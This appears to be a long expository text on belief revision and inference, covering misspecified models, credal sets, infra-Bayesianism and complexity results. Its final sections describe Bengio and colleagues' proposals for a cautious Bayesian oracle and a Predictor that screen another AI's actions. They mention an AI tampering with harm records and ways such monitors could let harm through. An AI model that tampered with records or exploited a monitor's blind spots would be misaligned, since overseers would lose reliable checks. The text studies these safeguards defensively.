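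In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen describe a worse failure in a very ordinary statistical problem. They generated data in which a few variables predicted an outcome through a simple linear formula. About half of the data points fitted the formula exactly, and the rest were noisy. The best formula was on the reasoner's list, but every hypothesis wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. As the sample grew, credence moved to formulas with more and more irrelevant variables, and these predicted badly. The complicated formulas agree with each other at the noiseless points and disagree elsewhere. Conditioning favors a mixture of them because it can imitate uneven noise, which no single hypothesis on the list can do.

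Their remedy is to take the probability that each hypothesis gives the data and raise it to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. With a power of one half, evidence that favours a hypothesis by 100 to 1 counts as only 10 to 1. Their method learns the power from the data, and it worked much better than ordinary conditioning in their tests. But a reasoner who plans to use this method plans to violate conditioning, so Lewis's betting argument applies.

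### When including the truth is not enough

If the true hypothesis has positive credence and the evidence can distinguish it from its rivals, conditioning on more and more data will concentrate credence on it. But in a very large space, every individual hypothesis may have zero credence. An example is the space of all probability distributions over the whole numbers, where each distribution is a possible pattern for how many minutes late the ferry will be. A prior on this space can still give positive credence to every neighbourhood of the truth, meaning every group of distributions that almost match it on some finite set of values.

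Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a reasoner can fail to converge on the truth even if its prior gives credence to every neighbourhood of the truth. In an example that Freedman had published in 1963, the reasoner has such a prior and the true pattern is a geometric distribution, in which each value's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. The distribution's parameter is 1/4, but the reasoner becomes certain that it is 3/4. This can happen because two distributions may agree closely on common values and differ enormously on rare ones. The hypotheses near the truth can all make some rare values far too improbable, so they lose credence when those values occur. Diaconis and Freedman also found failures in the practical problem of estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown pattern. With a fairly standard prior, the estimate can keep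 jumping between two wrong values.

Lorraine Schwartz gave a sufficient condition in 1965 that measures neighbourhoods by the logarithmic penalty, so that mistakes about rare values count. But a reasoner can't tell from its own credences that the condition fails. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a reasoner whose hypotheses are distinguishable is certain in advance that conditioning will lead it to the truth. Freedman's example doesn't contradict this, because its prior gives a total credence of zero to the truths that conditioning fails to reach.

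### Keeping the old ratios

When the islander hears that there is no ferry any more, she can add new worlds to her list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F),

where E and F are any two events that the reasoner already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are its credences before and after it becomes aware of more. Conditioning removes worlds and keeps the ratios among the rest, while this rule adds worlds and keeps the ratios among the old ones. If the islander had credence 0.36 in a late ferry and 0.64 in a punctual one, and now gives 0.10 to "no ferry", the old credences fall to 0.324 and 0.576. The rule doesn't say where the 0.10 comes from.

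Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than that they are just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you had not considered. This should lower your credence in an affair relative to a warm friendship.

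A defender could reply that the party is a new way of being warm friends, so the ratio between the two original explanations can stay the same. This reply doesn't work for their other example, which divides the old possibilities more finely without adding any. Suppose you are wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language will also matter. You know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Say you started with 0.5 for each genre, now have credence 0.8 in easy language, and give a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the ratio of thriller to comedy has changed from 1 to about 1.6.

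One way to save the rule is to split such changes into two steps, first adding possibilities while keeping the ratios, then conditioning on evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* develops a model of this kind, in which the beliefs we observe afterwards reflect both steps. This works well when someone has learned something. Halpern and Piermont (2020) note in *Dynamic Awareness* that a person who tells you about a possibility may also be giving you information. But the cinemagoer knew about the owner all along. If we can attribute any change in the ratios to hidden evidence, the rule tells us very little about what anyone should believe after their awareness grows.

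Someone who reveals a possibility may also have a reason for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this as an objection to using the rule in games, because new credences that keep the old ratios may not fit the other player's incentives. An islander who hears about the ferry company's debts from a rival boat owner should consider why the owner mentioned them.

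### Reserving belief for the unlisted

A reasoner can prepare for surprises by giving some credence to "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. When someone proposes a new theory, it takes its credence from the catch-all, so the credences in the old theories don't have to change.

Conditioning requires a probability for the evidence if the catch-all is true. Suppose two theories have credences 0.6 and 0.3, and the catch-all has 0.1. An experiment gives a result that has probability 0.01 under the first theory and 0.02 under the second. If the result has probability 0.001 under the catch-all, credence in the catch-all falls to 0.008. If the result has probability 0.5 under the catch-all, that credence rises to 0.81. Nobody can work out the right probability, because it depends on theories that nobody has thought of. Wesley Salmon suggested that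 scientists should only compare the theories they have. In this example, the two theories are now equally credible, whatever the credence in the catch-all. This comparison is enough for choosing a theory to work on, but someone deciding whether to rely on one of them needs to know whether its credence is 0.50 or 0.10.

When observations are repeated, the record of past surprises can help set the credence in a new kind of outcome. A rule from species-sampling statistics gives this credence as θ/(n + θ) after n observations, and divides the rest among the known kinds in proportion to how often each has occurred. If θ is 1 and the ferry has been punctual 12 times, late 7 times and forced to turn back once, the credence in a new kind of outcome is 1/21, or about 0.05. When a new kind occurs, the old kinds keep their ratio of 12 to 7 to 1, as reverse Bayesianism requires. *Predicting the Unpredictable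 under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to this kind of sampling. However, the rule requires a choice of θ and doesn't help with one-off questions, such as whether physics will need a new theory.

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model handles unlisted possibilities in another way. A reasoner distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of worlds, including the empty set. To combine two independent sources, it takes each pair of sets, one from each source, multiplies the beliefs assigned to them, and assigns the product to the set of worlds they share. If they share none, the product goes to the empty set. Under the model's open-world rule, it stays there as belief that the truth is not on the list.

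Suppose the harbour's report supports "late" with 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted between "late" and "on time". A passenger's report supports "on time" with 0.8 and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Combining them gives 0.18 to "late", 0.08 to "on time", 0.02 to the pair, and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the empty set. The 0.72 measures the conflict between the reports, which may be a sign that the ferry has been cancelled. Dempster's rule, an older method, discards the 0.72 and rescales the rest, which gives "late" 0.64.

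However, conflict is a poor measure of whether something is missing. The passenger might be wrong. Belief can also accumulate on the empty set when all the sources agree. If ten independent sources each give 0.5 to "late" and 0.5 to "on time", the rule puts 99.8% of the combined belief on the empty set, although there is no evidence of a third possibility. When the reasoner has to bet, Smets's method discards the belief in the empty set and rescales the rest, so the warning has no effect on the odds.

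### Sets of probability distributions

A reasoner that doesn't know which distribution is right can also hold a set of them, called a credal set if it is closed and convex (so that it includes every weighted average of its members). The tutorial *crisp supra decision processes* gives the example of a tiger population whose risk of extinction depends on how well its habitats are connected. Conservationists can't measure this connectivity well, so they put the annual risk without intervention between 0.08 and 0.20. The set includes all the distributions in that range, and none of them has special status.

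The standard way to revise such a set is to condition every member that gives the evidence positive probability. This can cause dilation, where evidence widens the range of credences. In an example from the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Let d be the unknown probability that the tosses match. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is ½ × d + ½ × (1 − d) = ½, whatever d is. If the first toss lands heads, this probability becomes d, and if it lands tails, it becomes 1 − d. Either way, the reasoner's range of credences widens from exactly ½ to everything between 0 and 1. Each member of the set has the martingale property, but the reasoner knows in advance that the range will widen.

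Dilation can be reasonable, since the first toss raises a question that the reasoner can't answer. It causes trouble when the reasoner also chooses whatever has the best worst case. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example, adapted here to the ferry. The ferry is late with probability 2/3. The harbour flies a red or a blue flag every morning, and the islander has no idea how the flag relates to the ferry. Her set therefore contains every joint distribution of flags and ferries in which the ferry is late with probability 2/3. She wants to predict correctly as often as possible. Before seeing the flag, her best plan is to predict "late" whatever the colour, which is wrong a third of the time. After she sees a red flag and conditions every distribution in the set on it, the probability of a late ferry could be anything, so her best option is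 to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The same is true of a blue flag. She knows this beforehand, so by her own standards she would be better off not looking.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency by imagining an opponent who chooses the distribution. The islander should stick to her plan if the opponent has to choose before the flag goes up, but she should toss the coin if the opponent can wait to see the flag. So whether conditioning is right depends on which opponent she is trying to protect herself against.

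They also prove that the conflict disappears if the set is rectangular and every member gives every observation positive probability. A rectangular set contains every distribution built by taking the probabilities of the flags from one member and the forecast for each colour from any member. The islander's set isn't rectangular. In one member, red always means "late", and in another, blue always does. Combining these two forecasts gives a distribution in which the ferry is late every day, which contradicts the 2/3. To make her set rectangular, she would have to add every other distribution and so give up the only thing she knows about the ferry.

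Their results on calibration are similar. If she ignores the flag and always forecasts 2/3, she will be calibrated however the flags work. A forecast of "between 0 and 1" is also calibrated, but only because it can't be wrong. Grünwald and Halpern therefore look for rules that are sharply calibrated, meaning that no other calibrated rule gives narrower sets. They show that for any convex set of probabilities, some way of grouping the possible observations gives a sharply calibrated rule, which conditions only on the group the observation belongs to. Here all the flags belong in one group, so the rule ignores them. If the set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning is sharply calibrated.

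Conditioning every member also ignores how well each one predicted the evidence. Suppose the set contains only two distributions. Under one, the flag is red on 99% of days, and the ferry is late on 99% of those. Under the other, the flag is red on 1% of days, and the ferry is late on 1% of those. A red flag favours the first by 99 to 1, but conditioning keeps both, and the probability of a late ferry ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. There are other rules for revising sets, including a version of Dempster's. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) studies when sets stabilize under repeated use of such rules, and notes that conflicts between data sources or opinions can prevent this.

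### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that have to act in a world too complex for them to model. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "the ferry is never late on Sundays" can be true even if the agent has no idea what happens on other days. The agent values each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set for that action, and chooses the action with the highest value.

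The update rule avoids the islander's inconsistency by keeping track of two things that ordinary conditioning discards. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give it as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is a distribution, λ is its weight, and b is an offset, which starts at 0. L is 1 in worlds that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and g is the reward. The rule removes the worlds that don't fit the observation without rescaling each distribution separately, so distributions that gave the observation a low probability get less weight. It also adds to b the reward the agent would have expected in the removed worlds. A final step rescales the whole set together.

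Suppose the islander gets 1 point for a correct prediction and had planned to predict "late" if she saw a blue flag. She sees a red one. The table shows the two most extreme members of her set before the final rescaling, which wouldn't change her choice. In each sum, the first number is her expected score from red-flag days and the second is the offset.

| Prediction | If red always means late | If red always means on time | Worst case |
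|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| On time | 0 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/3 + 0 | 1/6 + 2/3 | 1/3 |

No other member gives a lower worst case, so she predicts "late", as she had planned. When the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

The drawback of this consistency is that beliefs now depend on goals. The offset contains the agent's reward and its plans for situations that didn't arise, so two agents with the same initial set and the same evidence can reach different belief states if their goals differ. It is hard to see how a group could pool such states, or how to check their calibration.

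Planning for the worst case could also make an agent paralysed or paranoid. An infra-Bayesian agent can reduce this problem by giving ordinary credences to several hypotheses and assuming the worst only within each. If disaster is certain under one hypothesis whatever the agent does, that hypothesis lowers the value of every action equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. But the agent still needs a prior over the hypotheses, and it still assumes the worst about anything they leave unspecified.

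Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on simple repeated choices between two options. One option paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky, while the ordinary Bayesian agent assigned a probability to that possibility. Regret is the expected reward lost by not following the best policy for the actual world. These are the median regrets for agents that always chose the option that looked best.

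| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's initial credence in a risky world | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the mostly safe worlds, each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such choices. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided catastrophe by almost never taking the better option. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing from the list, because the Bayesian agent in the second row had the right hypothesis on its list but gave it far too little credence.

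The theoretical guarantees do cover missing truths. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis is true if, in every round, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the set that the hypothesis gives for the chosen action. The world can otherwise behave in any way, and can even react to the agent's past choices. They define regret against a hypothesis M over T rounds as

T × (the best reward per round that M guarantees) − (the expected total reward),

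in the worst environment that fits M. Several hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret against all of them does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, or better.

Their algorithm forms its forecasts with an imaginary betting market, as does logical induction, discussed later. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast when that forecast falls outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error relative to a true one has a 99% chance of staying below ln(200,000), or about 12, however many rounds there are. The error is measured as a squared distance between distributions. Another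 bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic.

The latest bounds are for tasks with many episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has regret of at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Regret per episode shrinks towards zero under both bounds, but faster under the new one. For a related class of problems that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studied, the bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square.

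These improvements appear only in the long run. The new bound for episodes grows faster with the number of states. With both bounds on the same reward scale and the omitted factors ignored, it is better only after about S⁷ × A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states (S) and two actions (A). The new algorithm is also computationally inefficient, unlike the one for the earlier bound. Whether an efficient algorithm could have regret that grows only as √T is an open problem.

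An agent can make the problem smaller by merging states. If the risk of a cancelled ferry tomorrow is 0.05 after a calm day and 0.20 after a rough one, an agent that doesn't distinguish calm days from rough ones can represent the risk as the range from 0.05 to 0.20. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains that any performance the agent can guarantee in the simplified model also holds in the full one. But the guarantee gets weaker as the ranges get wider. The agent also still needs a true hypothesis on its list, even if that hypothesis describes only a small part of the world. Without one, the theorems don't guarantee any level of performance.

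## The cost of exact reasoning in huge finite spaces, and what approximations give up

A reasoner can have a finite list of worlds that includes the true one and still be unable to work out what to believe, because the list is too long to go through, as with the basketball tournament. Some problems have cleverer methods that get the same answers without visiting every world, but for others there is strong evidence that nobody will find one.

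### Five classes of problem

The basic problem, called satisfiability, is to decide whether a set of statements is consistent. With n yes/no questions, trying every world can take 2^n steps, but checking whether a given world fits all the statements is quick. Computer scientists use such differences between searching and checking to sort yes/no problems into classes.

| Class | Problems in the class |
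|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as a world that fits all the statements. |
| co-NP | Every "no" has such a proof, as when one counterexample shows that B doesn't follow from A. |
| Θ₂ᵖ | An algorithm could solve them in polynomial time if it could put a few questions (a number that grows only logarithmically) to a device that answers any NP problem instantly. |
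| Δ₂ᵖ | The same, but with a polynomial number of questions to the device. |

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so are thousands of other problems that people have tried for decades to solve quickly. Few computer scientists expect a fast algorithm for any of them.

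### Where the difficulty comes from

Suppose a reasoner has credence 1 in each of several statements. These credences are coherent exactly when some world makes all the statements true, so a method that always recognises coherence would also solve satisfiability. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that checking coherence is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because any m coherent credences fit some distribution that uses at most m + 1 worlds. For 100 credences, a list of 101 worlds and their weights is enough to prove coherence, however large the space. The hard part is finding those worlds. (A system can still check small groups of related credences, as discussed later.)

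Bayesian networks store credences compactly, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that getting exact answers from them is NP-hard. To see why, take 100 yes/no questions and 400 statements of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Satisfiability is NP-complete even for statements this simple. We can turn the problem into a network as follows:

- Each question becomes a variable with probability 1/2.
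- Each statement becomes a variable that is true exactly when the statement is. Its parents are the three questions it mentions.
- A chain of further variables combines the statements. One is true if the first two statements are true, the next if the third is true as well, and so on.

The last variable in the chain, "all", is true in exactly the worlds that satisfy every statement. Its probability is the number of such worlds divided by 2^100, so it is above zero exactly when the statements are consistent. The network has only 899 variables and needs fewer than 5,000 numbers, but a method that could always compute this probability quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly.

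Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that settling for approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty. A fast method whose conditional credences were always within 0.49 of the correct value would also solve satisfiability, although this guarantee is barely better than that of always answering 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. We would first use the method to estimate the credence that A is true given that "all" is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the correct value is above 0.01, so A is true in at least one world that satisfies every statement, and we can fix A as true. Otherwise the correct value is at most 0.99, and we can fix A as false. Doing this for all 100 questions gives a complete world, which we check against the statements. If it fails, no world satisfies them.

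Outright beliefs are no easier to revise. Almeida and Casals give the worst-case complexity of AGM revision as co-NP-complete, and the difficulty arises even when the new information is compatible with the old beliefs. In that case the reasoner just adds the information, but checking whether it now believes q still means checking whether q follows from everything it has accepted, which is co-NP-complete.

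Sequences of revisions are harder. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) reports that deciding whether a reasoner ends up believing a statement is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for several standard rules. The rules differ in how hard it is to compare two worlds. Under lexicographic revision, every world that fits the news moves ahead of every world that doesn't, so the more plausible of two worlds is the one that fits the latest piece of news on which they differ. Finding it takes polynomial time. Under natural revision, only the most plausible worlds that fit the news move to the front. To know whether a given world moved, the reasoner has to check whether a more plausible world also fitted, which requires a search. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) shows that a revision rule can encode any Turing machine and still satisfy the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates.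 The postulates therefore put no useful limit on how much computation a rule may require.

How much computation it takes to combine a group's judgments depends on the rule. One rule, described in Endriss's *Judgment Aggregation* (2016), chooses the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the members. Computing its result is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. The premise-based rule takes only polynomial time if the premises are the basic questions and their answers settle all the others.

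Another method that takes little computation is to accept a statement only if enough members do. With A, B and "A and B" on the agenda, a quota of more than two thirds guarantees consistency, because if three statements each have that much support, at least one member must accept all three, and no member accepts a contradiction. A group of 30 would need 21 votes. But the required quota rises with the size of the largest set of statements that is contradictory as a whole and consistent once any one of them is removed. With 99 claims and their conjunction on the agenda, that set has 100 statements and the quota has to exceed 99%, which leaves many questions undecided.

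### What a worst-case proof leaves open

Dagum and Luby's result means that every fast method must go badly wrong on some network, though its typical answer may still be better than a guess. Programs called SAT solvers, used to check computer chip designs, regularly settle consistency problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. For random three-part statements, the hard cases cluster around 4.3 statements per question. With far fewer statements, many worlds satisfy them all and a solver soon finds one, while with far more, contradictions tend to turn up early. An AI system's beliefs resemble neither chip designs nor random statements, so we can't infer from these findings how often it would meet a hard case.

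The same gap matters when computational hardness is supposed to protect against strategic voting. Suppose three people vote by majority on A, B and C, and the group derives "A or B" and "A or C" from the results. The first person rejects everything, the second accepts only A, and the third accepts B and C but not A. If everyone votes honestly, the group rejects all five statements and disagrees with the third person on four of them. If the third person pretends to accept A, the group accepts A and both derived statements, which leaves three disagreements. This lie is easy to find, but Endriss reports that deciding whether a voter can get a result closer to their own views by lying is NP-complete under the premise-based rule. He describes this as at least some protection, in the worst case and for agendas with large formulas.

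### Exact answers from structure

In a Bayesian network of 30 yes/no variables with at most three parents each, every variable needs one probability for each combination of its parents' values, so at most 2^3 = 8. The whole network needs at most 240 probabilities, while the full joint probability table needs 2^30 − 1, or more than a billion.

Exact methods use this structure by dealing with one variable at a time. In the ferry example, the credence in a late ferry is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36. The weather affects the meeting only through the ferry, so we can now drop the weather. The credence in a late meeting is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.35, as in the original table of eight worlds. A chain of 100 variables takes about 100 such steps.

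In a more densely connected network, removing a variable can leave a table that links all its neighbours. If no table covers more than 11 variables, a network of 300 variables needs at most 300 × 2^11 entries, or about 600,000. Limiting the number of parents keeps storage small but doesn't guarantee fast answers. The network of 899 variables also had at most three parents per variable, but its 400 statements link the 100 questions in so many ways that the tables can become enormous.

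*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1992) does something similar for Spohn's ranking functions. Its system ranks rules, such as "the ferry is on time" and "if there is a strike, the ferry is late", instead of ranking worlds. A world that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other world's rank is one more than the highest priority among the rules it breaks. A rule's priority is the rank of the most normal world where its condition and conclusion both hold, plus a number for the rule's firmness, which is zero here.

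The definitions refer to each other, so the procedure starts with rules that a reasoner can follow without breaking any others. "The ferry is on time" is one of these rules, so it gets priority 0. The strike rule gets priority 1 because following it means breaking the first rule.

| World | Rule it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No strike, on time | None | 0 |
| No strike, late | The ferry is on time | 1 |
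| Strike, late | The ferry is on time | 1 |
| Strike, on time | If there is a strike, the ferry is late | 2 |

When the islander hears of a strike, she expects a late ferry, because the ferry is late in the most plausible world that remains. Adding fifty yes-or-no questions would multiply the number of worlds by 2^50, but there would still be only two rules. She would also expect a late ferry on a rainy strike day, since neither rule mentions rain.

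To find the rank of a statement, the system sorts the rules by priority and runs a satisfiability test, which checks whether some world makes the statement true without breaking any rule in the top half of the list. Each test halves the part of the list left to search, so 1,000 rules take about ten tests. Ranking n rules beforehand takes on the order of n² log n tests. Each test can be hard, but for Horn rules, such as "if A and B, then C", it takes polynomial time, so the whole method does too.

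Using only the highest broken priority can make the system drop unrelated expectations. Suppose we add the rule "the café is open", also with priority 0. On a strike day the ferry is late, so the world has rank 1 whether the café is open or closed. The islander therefore stops expecting the café to be open, although the strike has nothing to do with it. A maximum-entropy version of the system adds up the penalties for all broken rules, so a closed café still makes a world less plausible. Goldszmidt and Pearl note that this version is NP-hard even for Horn rules.

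### Believing what the samples agree on

Programs that play bridge can't consider every possible deal. Many work with a small random sample of the deals that fit what they have seen, and replace any deal that a new card rules out. In *Sampling-Based Belief Revision*, Thielscher treats whatever is true in every sampled deal as the program's belief set. He proves that this kind of revision satisfies six of the eight AGM postulates but violates Vacuity and Subexpansion.

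In his example, another player holds two of six cards: ♣2, ♣3, ♠2, ♥3, ♦3 and ♦4. The program has sampled two possible hands, {♣3, ♦3} and {♣2, ♥3}, so it believes that the player has a club. It then learns that the player has no heart. This is compatible with its beliefs, because the first hand has no heart, so Vacuity requires the program to keep all its beliefs. But the program replaces the second hand, which has a heart, with {♠2, ♦4} and stops believing that the player has a club, which violates Vacuity.

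Subexpansion fails for a similar reason. If the program now adds the fact that the player has ♦3, only the first hand remains, so the program concludes that the player has ♣3. If it had learned both facts at once, it would have replaced the second hand with {♦3, ♦4} and would not have concluded that the player has ♣3.

Losing Vacuity matters here, even though there are good reasons to doubt the postulate, because those reasons come from cases where dropping a belief was sensible. In this example, 9 of the 15 possible hands contain a club, as do 7 of the 10 hands without a heart. Learning that the hand had no heart therefore raised the probability of a club from 0.60 to 0.70, yet the program stopped believing there was a club because of which hand it happened to draw next.

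It was also rash to believe outright in something with probability 0.60. Larger samples reduce this problem but can still miss rare events. A disaster with probability 1 in 1,000 is missing from 100 random samples about 90% of the time, and the program then believes that the disaster won't happen.

### Paying in time or in bias

Monte Carlo methods set the credence in a proposition to the share of sampled worlds in which it is true. To sample a world from a Bayesian network, a computer follows the arrows and draws each variable's value from that variable's table. About 26,500 samples are enough to estimate any one probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many variables there are.

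This works only before there is evidence. The simplest way to condition on evidence is to discard every sample that doesn't fit it, but if the evidence has probability one in a billion, only about one sample in a billion is kept. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this by starting from a world that fits the evidence and changing a few answers at a time, so that in the long run it visits each world in proportion to its posterior credence. But if two groups of plausible worlds have only very implausible ones between them, the computer may stay in one group for an impractically long time, and its estimates can look stable throughout.

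Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family, often one in which all variables are independent. They are usually faster, but running them longer doesn't remove the bias from the choice of family. Suppose either fog or engine trouble delayed the ferry, but not both, and the two are equally likely. The usual measure of closeness infinitely penalizes any credence in an impossible world, such as "both" or "neither". The only independent distributions that avoid this penalty assign probability 1 to one cause and 0 to the other, so the reasoner ends up certain of one cause when it should have credence 0.5 in each.

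The variational credences are coherent, since they come from a single distribution, but they are badly calibrated. Monte Carlo credences are coherent too if they all come from the same batch of samples, but a system that draws a new batch for each question could report 0.41 for rain and 0.60 for no rain.

### Training a network to sample

A system that faces many similar questions could instead do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network to sample from the posterior. One option is a generative flow network, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. It builds each hypothesis step by step and learns to choose the steps so that its probability of producing a hypothesis is proportional to a given weight. For a posterior, that weight is the prior credence in the hypothesis times the probability of the data given that hypothesis.

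The four worlds in the first table that fit a late ferry have weights 0.18, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03. We can picture each weight as the amount of water that reaches that world through branching pipes from a single source. The two rainy worlds receive 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24 units and the two dry ones receive 0.12, so the source supplies 0.36. The network samples "rain" with probability 0.24/0.36, or 2/3, and then "late meeting" with probability 0.18/0.24, or 3/4. It therefore produces "rain, late meeting" half the time, which matches the posterior of 0.50.

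A large space has too many weights to add up, so the network estimates the flow at each point. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the flow into a point and the flow out of it, at the points the network visits as it builds hypotheses. The flow at a finished hypothesis has to equal its weight. If every difference is zero, the network samples exactly from the posterior.

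The method is useful for hypotheses such as causal diagrams. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 diagrams, and the network can build any of them one arrow at a time. A diagram with many arrows can be built in many orders, so a sampler that ignored this would produce it too often. The method prevents this by requiring the flows along all routes to a diagram to sum to that diagram's weight.

Once trained, the network needs only a few steps to produce a sample. But the hardness results still apply to training. If the weights come from a satisfiability problem, nearly every finished world has weight zero, and training may never find one with nonzero weight. The network may also miss a whole group of good hypotheses, and the differences at the points it visited wouldn't reveal this.

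### Asking the most worried plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop generative flow networks, wants to use trained approximations of the posterior to make AI systems safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out his proposal for a "Scientist AI", which estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. The paper suggests using it to check each action another AI proposes and block those that are too risky.

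An average over theories could miss a danger that only one of them predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore use the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory. They rank theories by posterior credence and keep a theory if its credence is at least α times the total credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. In this example, α is 0.03.

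| Theory | Posterior credence | Fraction of combined credence | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.02. The cautious estimate is 0.30, from the third theory, while the fourth is too implausible to count. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action:

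P(harm under the true theory) ≤ highest P(harm) under any theory kept,

provided α is less than δ times the prior credence in the true theory.

The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior credence in the true theory. If that theory generates the data, this quantity never increases on average. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying their money by 100. So with probability at least 1 − δ, credence in the true theory never falls below δ times its prior value. In that case the true theory is always among those kept, because δ times its prior value is more than α.

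The theorem assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has positive prior credence, that posteriors are exact, and that harm is suitably defined. Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee can require too much caution to be useful. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's description and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, a 99% guarantee needs α to be below 10^−303. With α that small, almost any theory would pass, and some would probably predict disaster whatever the AI did.

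A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm also fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If an AI tampered with the records, the two theories would diverge. Both stay on the list if α is small enough, so the safeguard could block the first attempt at tampering, but only if tampering counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, which gave 1,024 theories, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The machine exploded if a reward was too high. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns for each setting. With α near 0, the safeguard blocked almost everything, and with α near 1, it allowed frequent explosions. In between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. So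 the experiment shows little practical benefit from the extra caution. It also leaves out the main difficulty of large spaces, where nobody can compute the posterior exactly. For such spaces, Bengio and colleagues suggest trained samplers, and they list the effect of the samplers' errors as an open problem.

### Safety when the posterior is only approximate

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take up that problem. Their Predictor is a neural network that estimates posterior credences in statements in ordinary language. A second network, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might bear on a question, and the Predictor judges them and averages over the results. Safety rests on two features of the training:

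- The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
- Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world as a result of its answers.

A separate safeguard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by too much. The remaining worry is that the Predictor underestimates harm in just the pattern that lets a disaster through. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the safeguard would still raise the log-odds of harm above a chosen limit, and proves that

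P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

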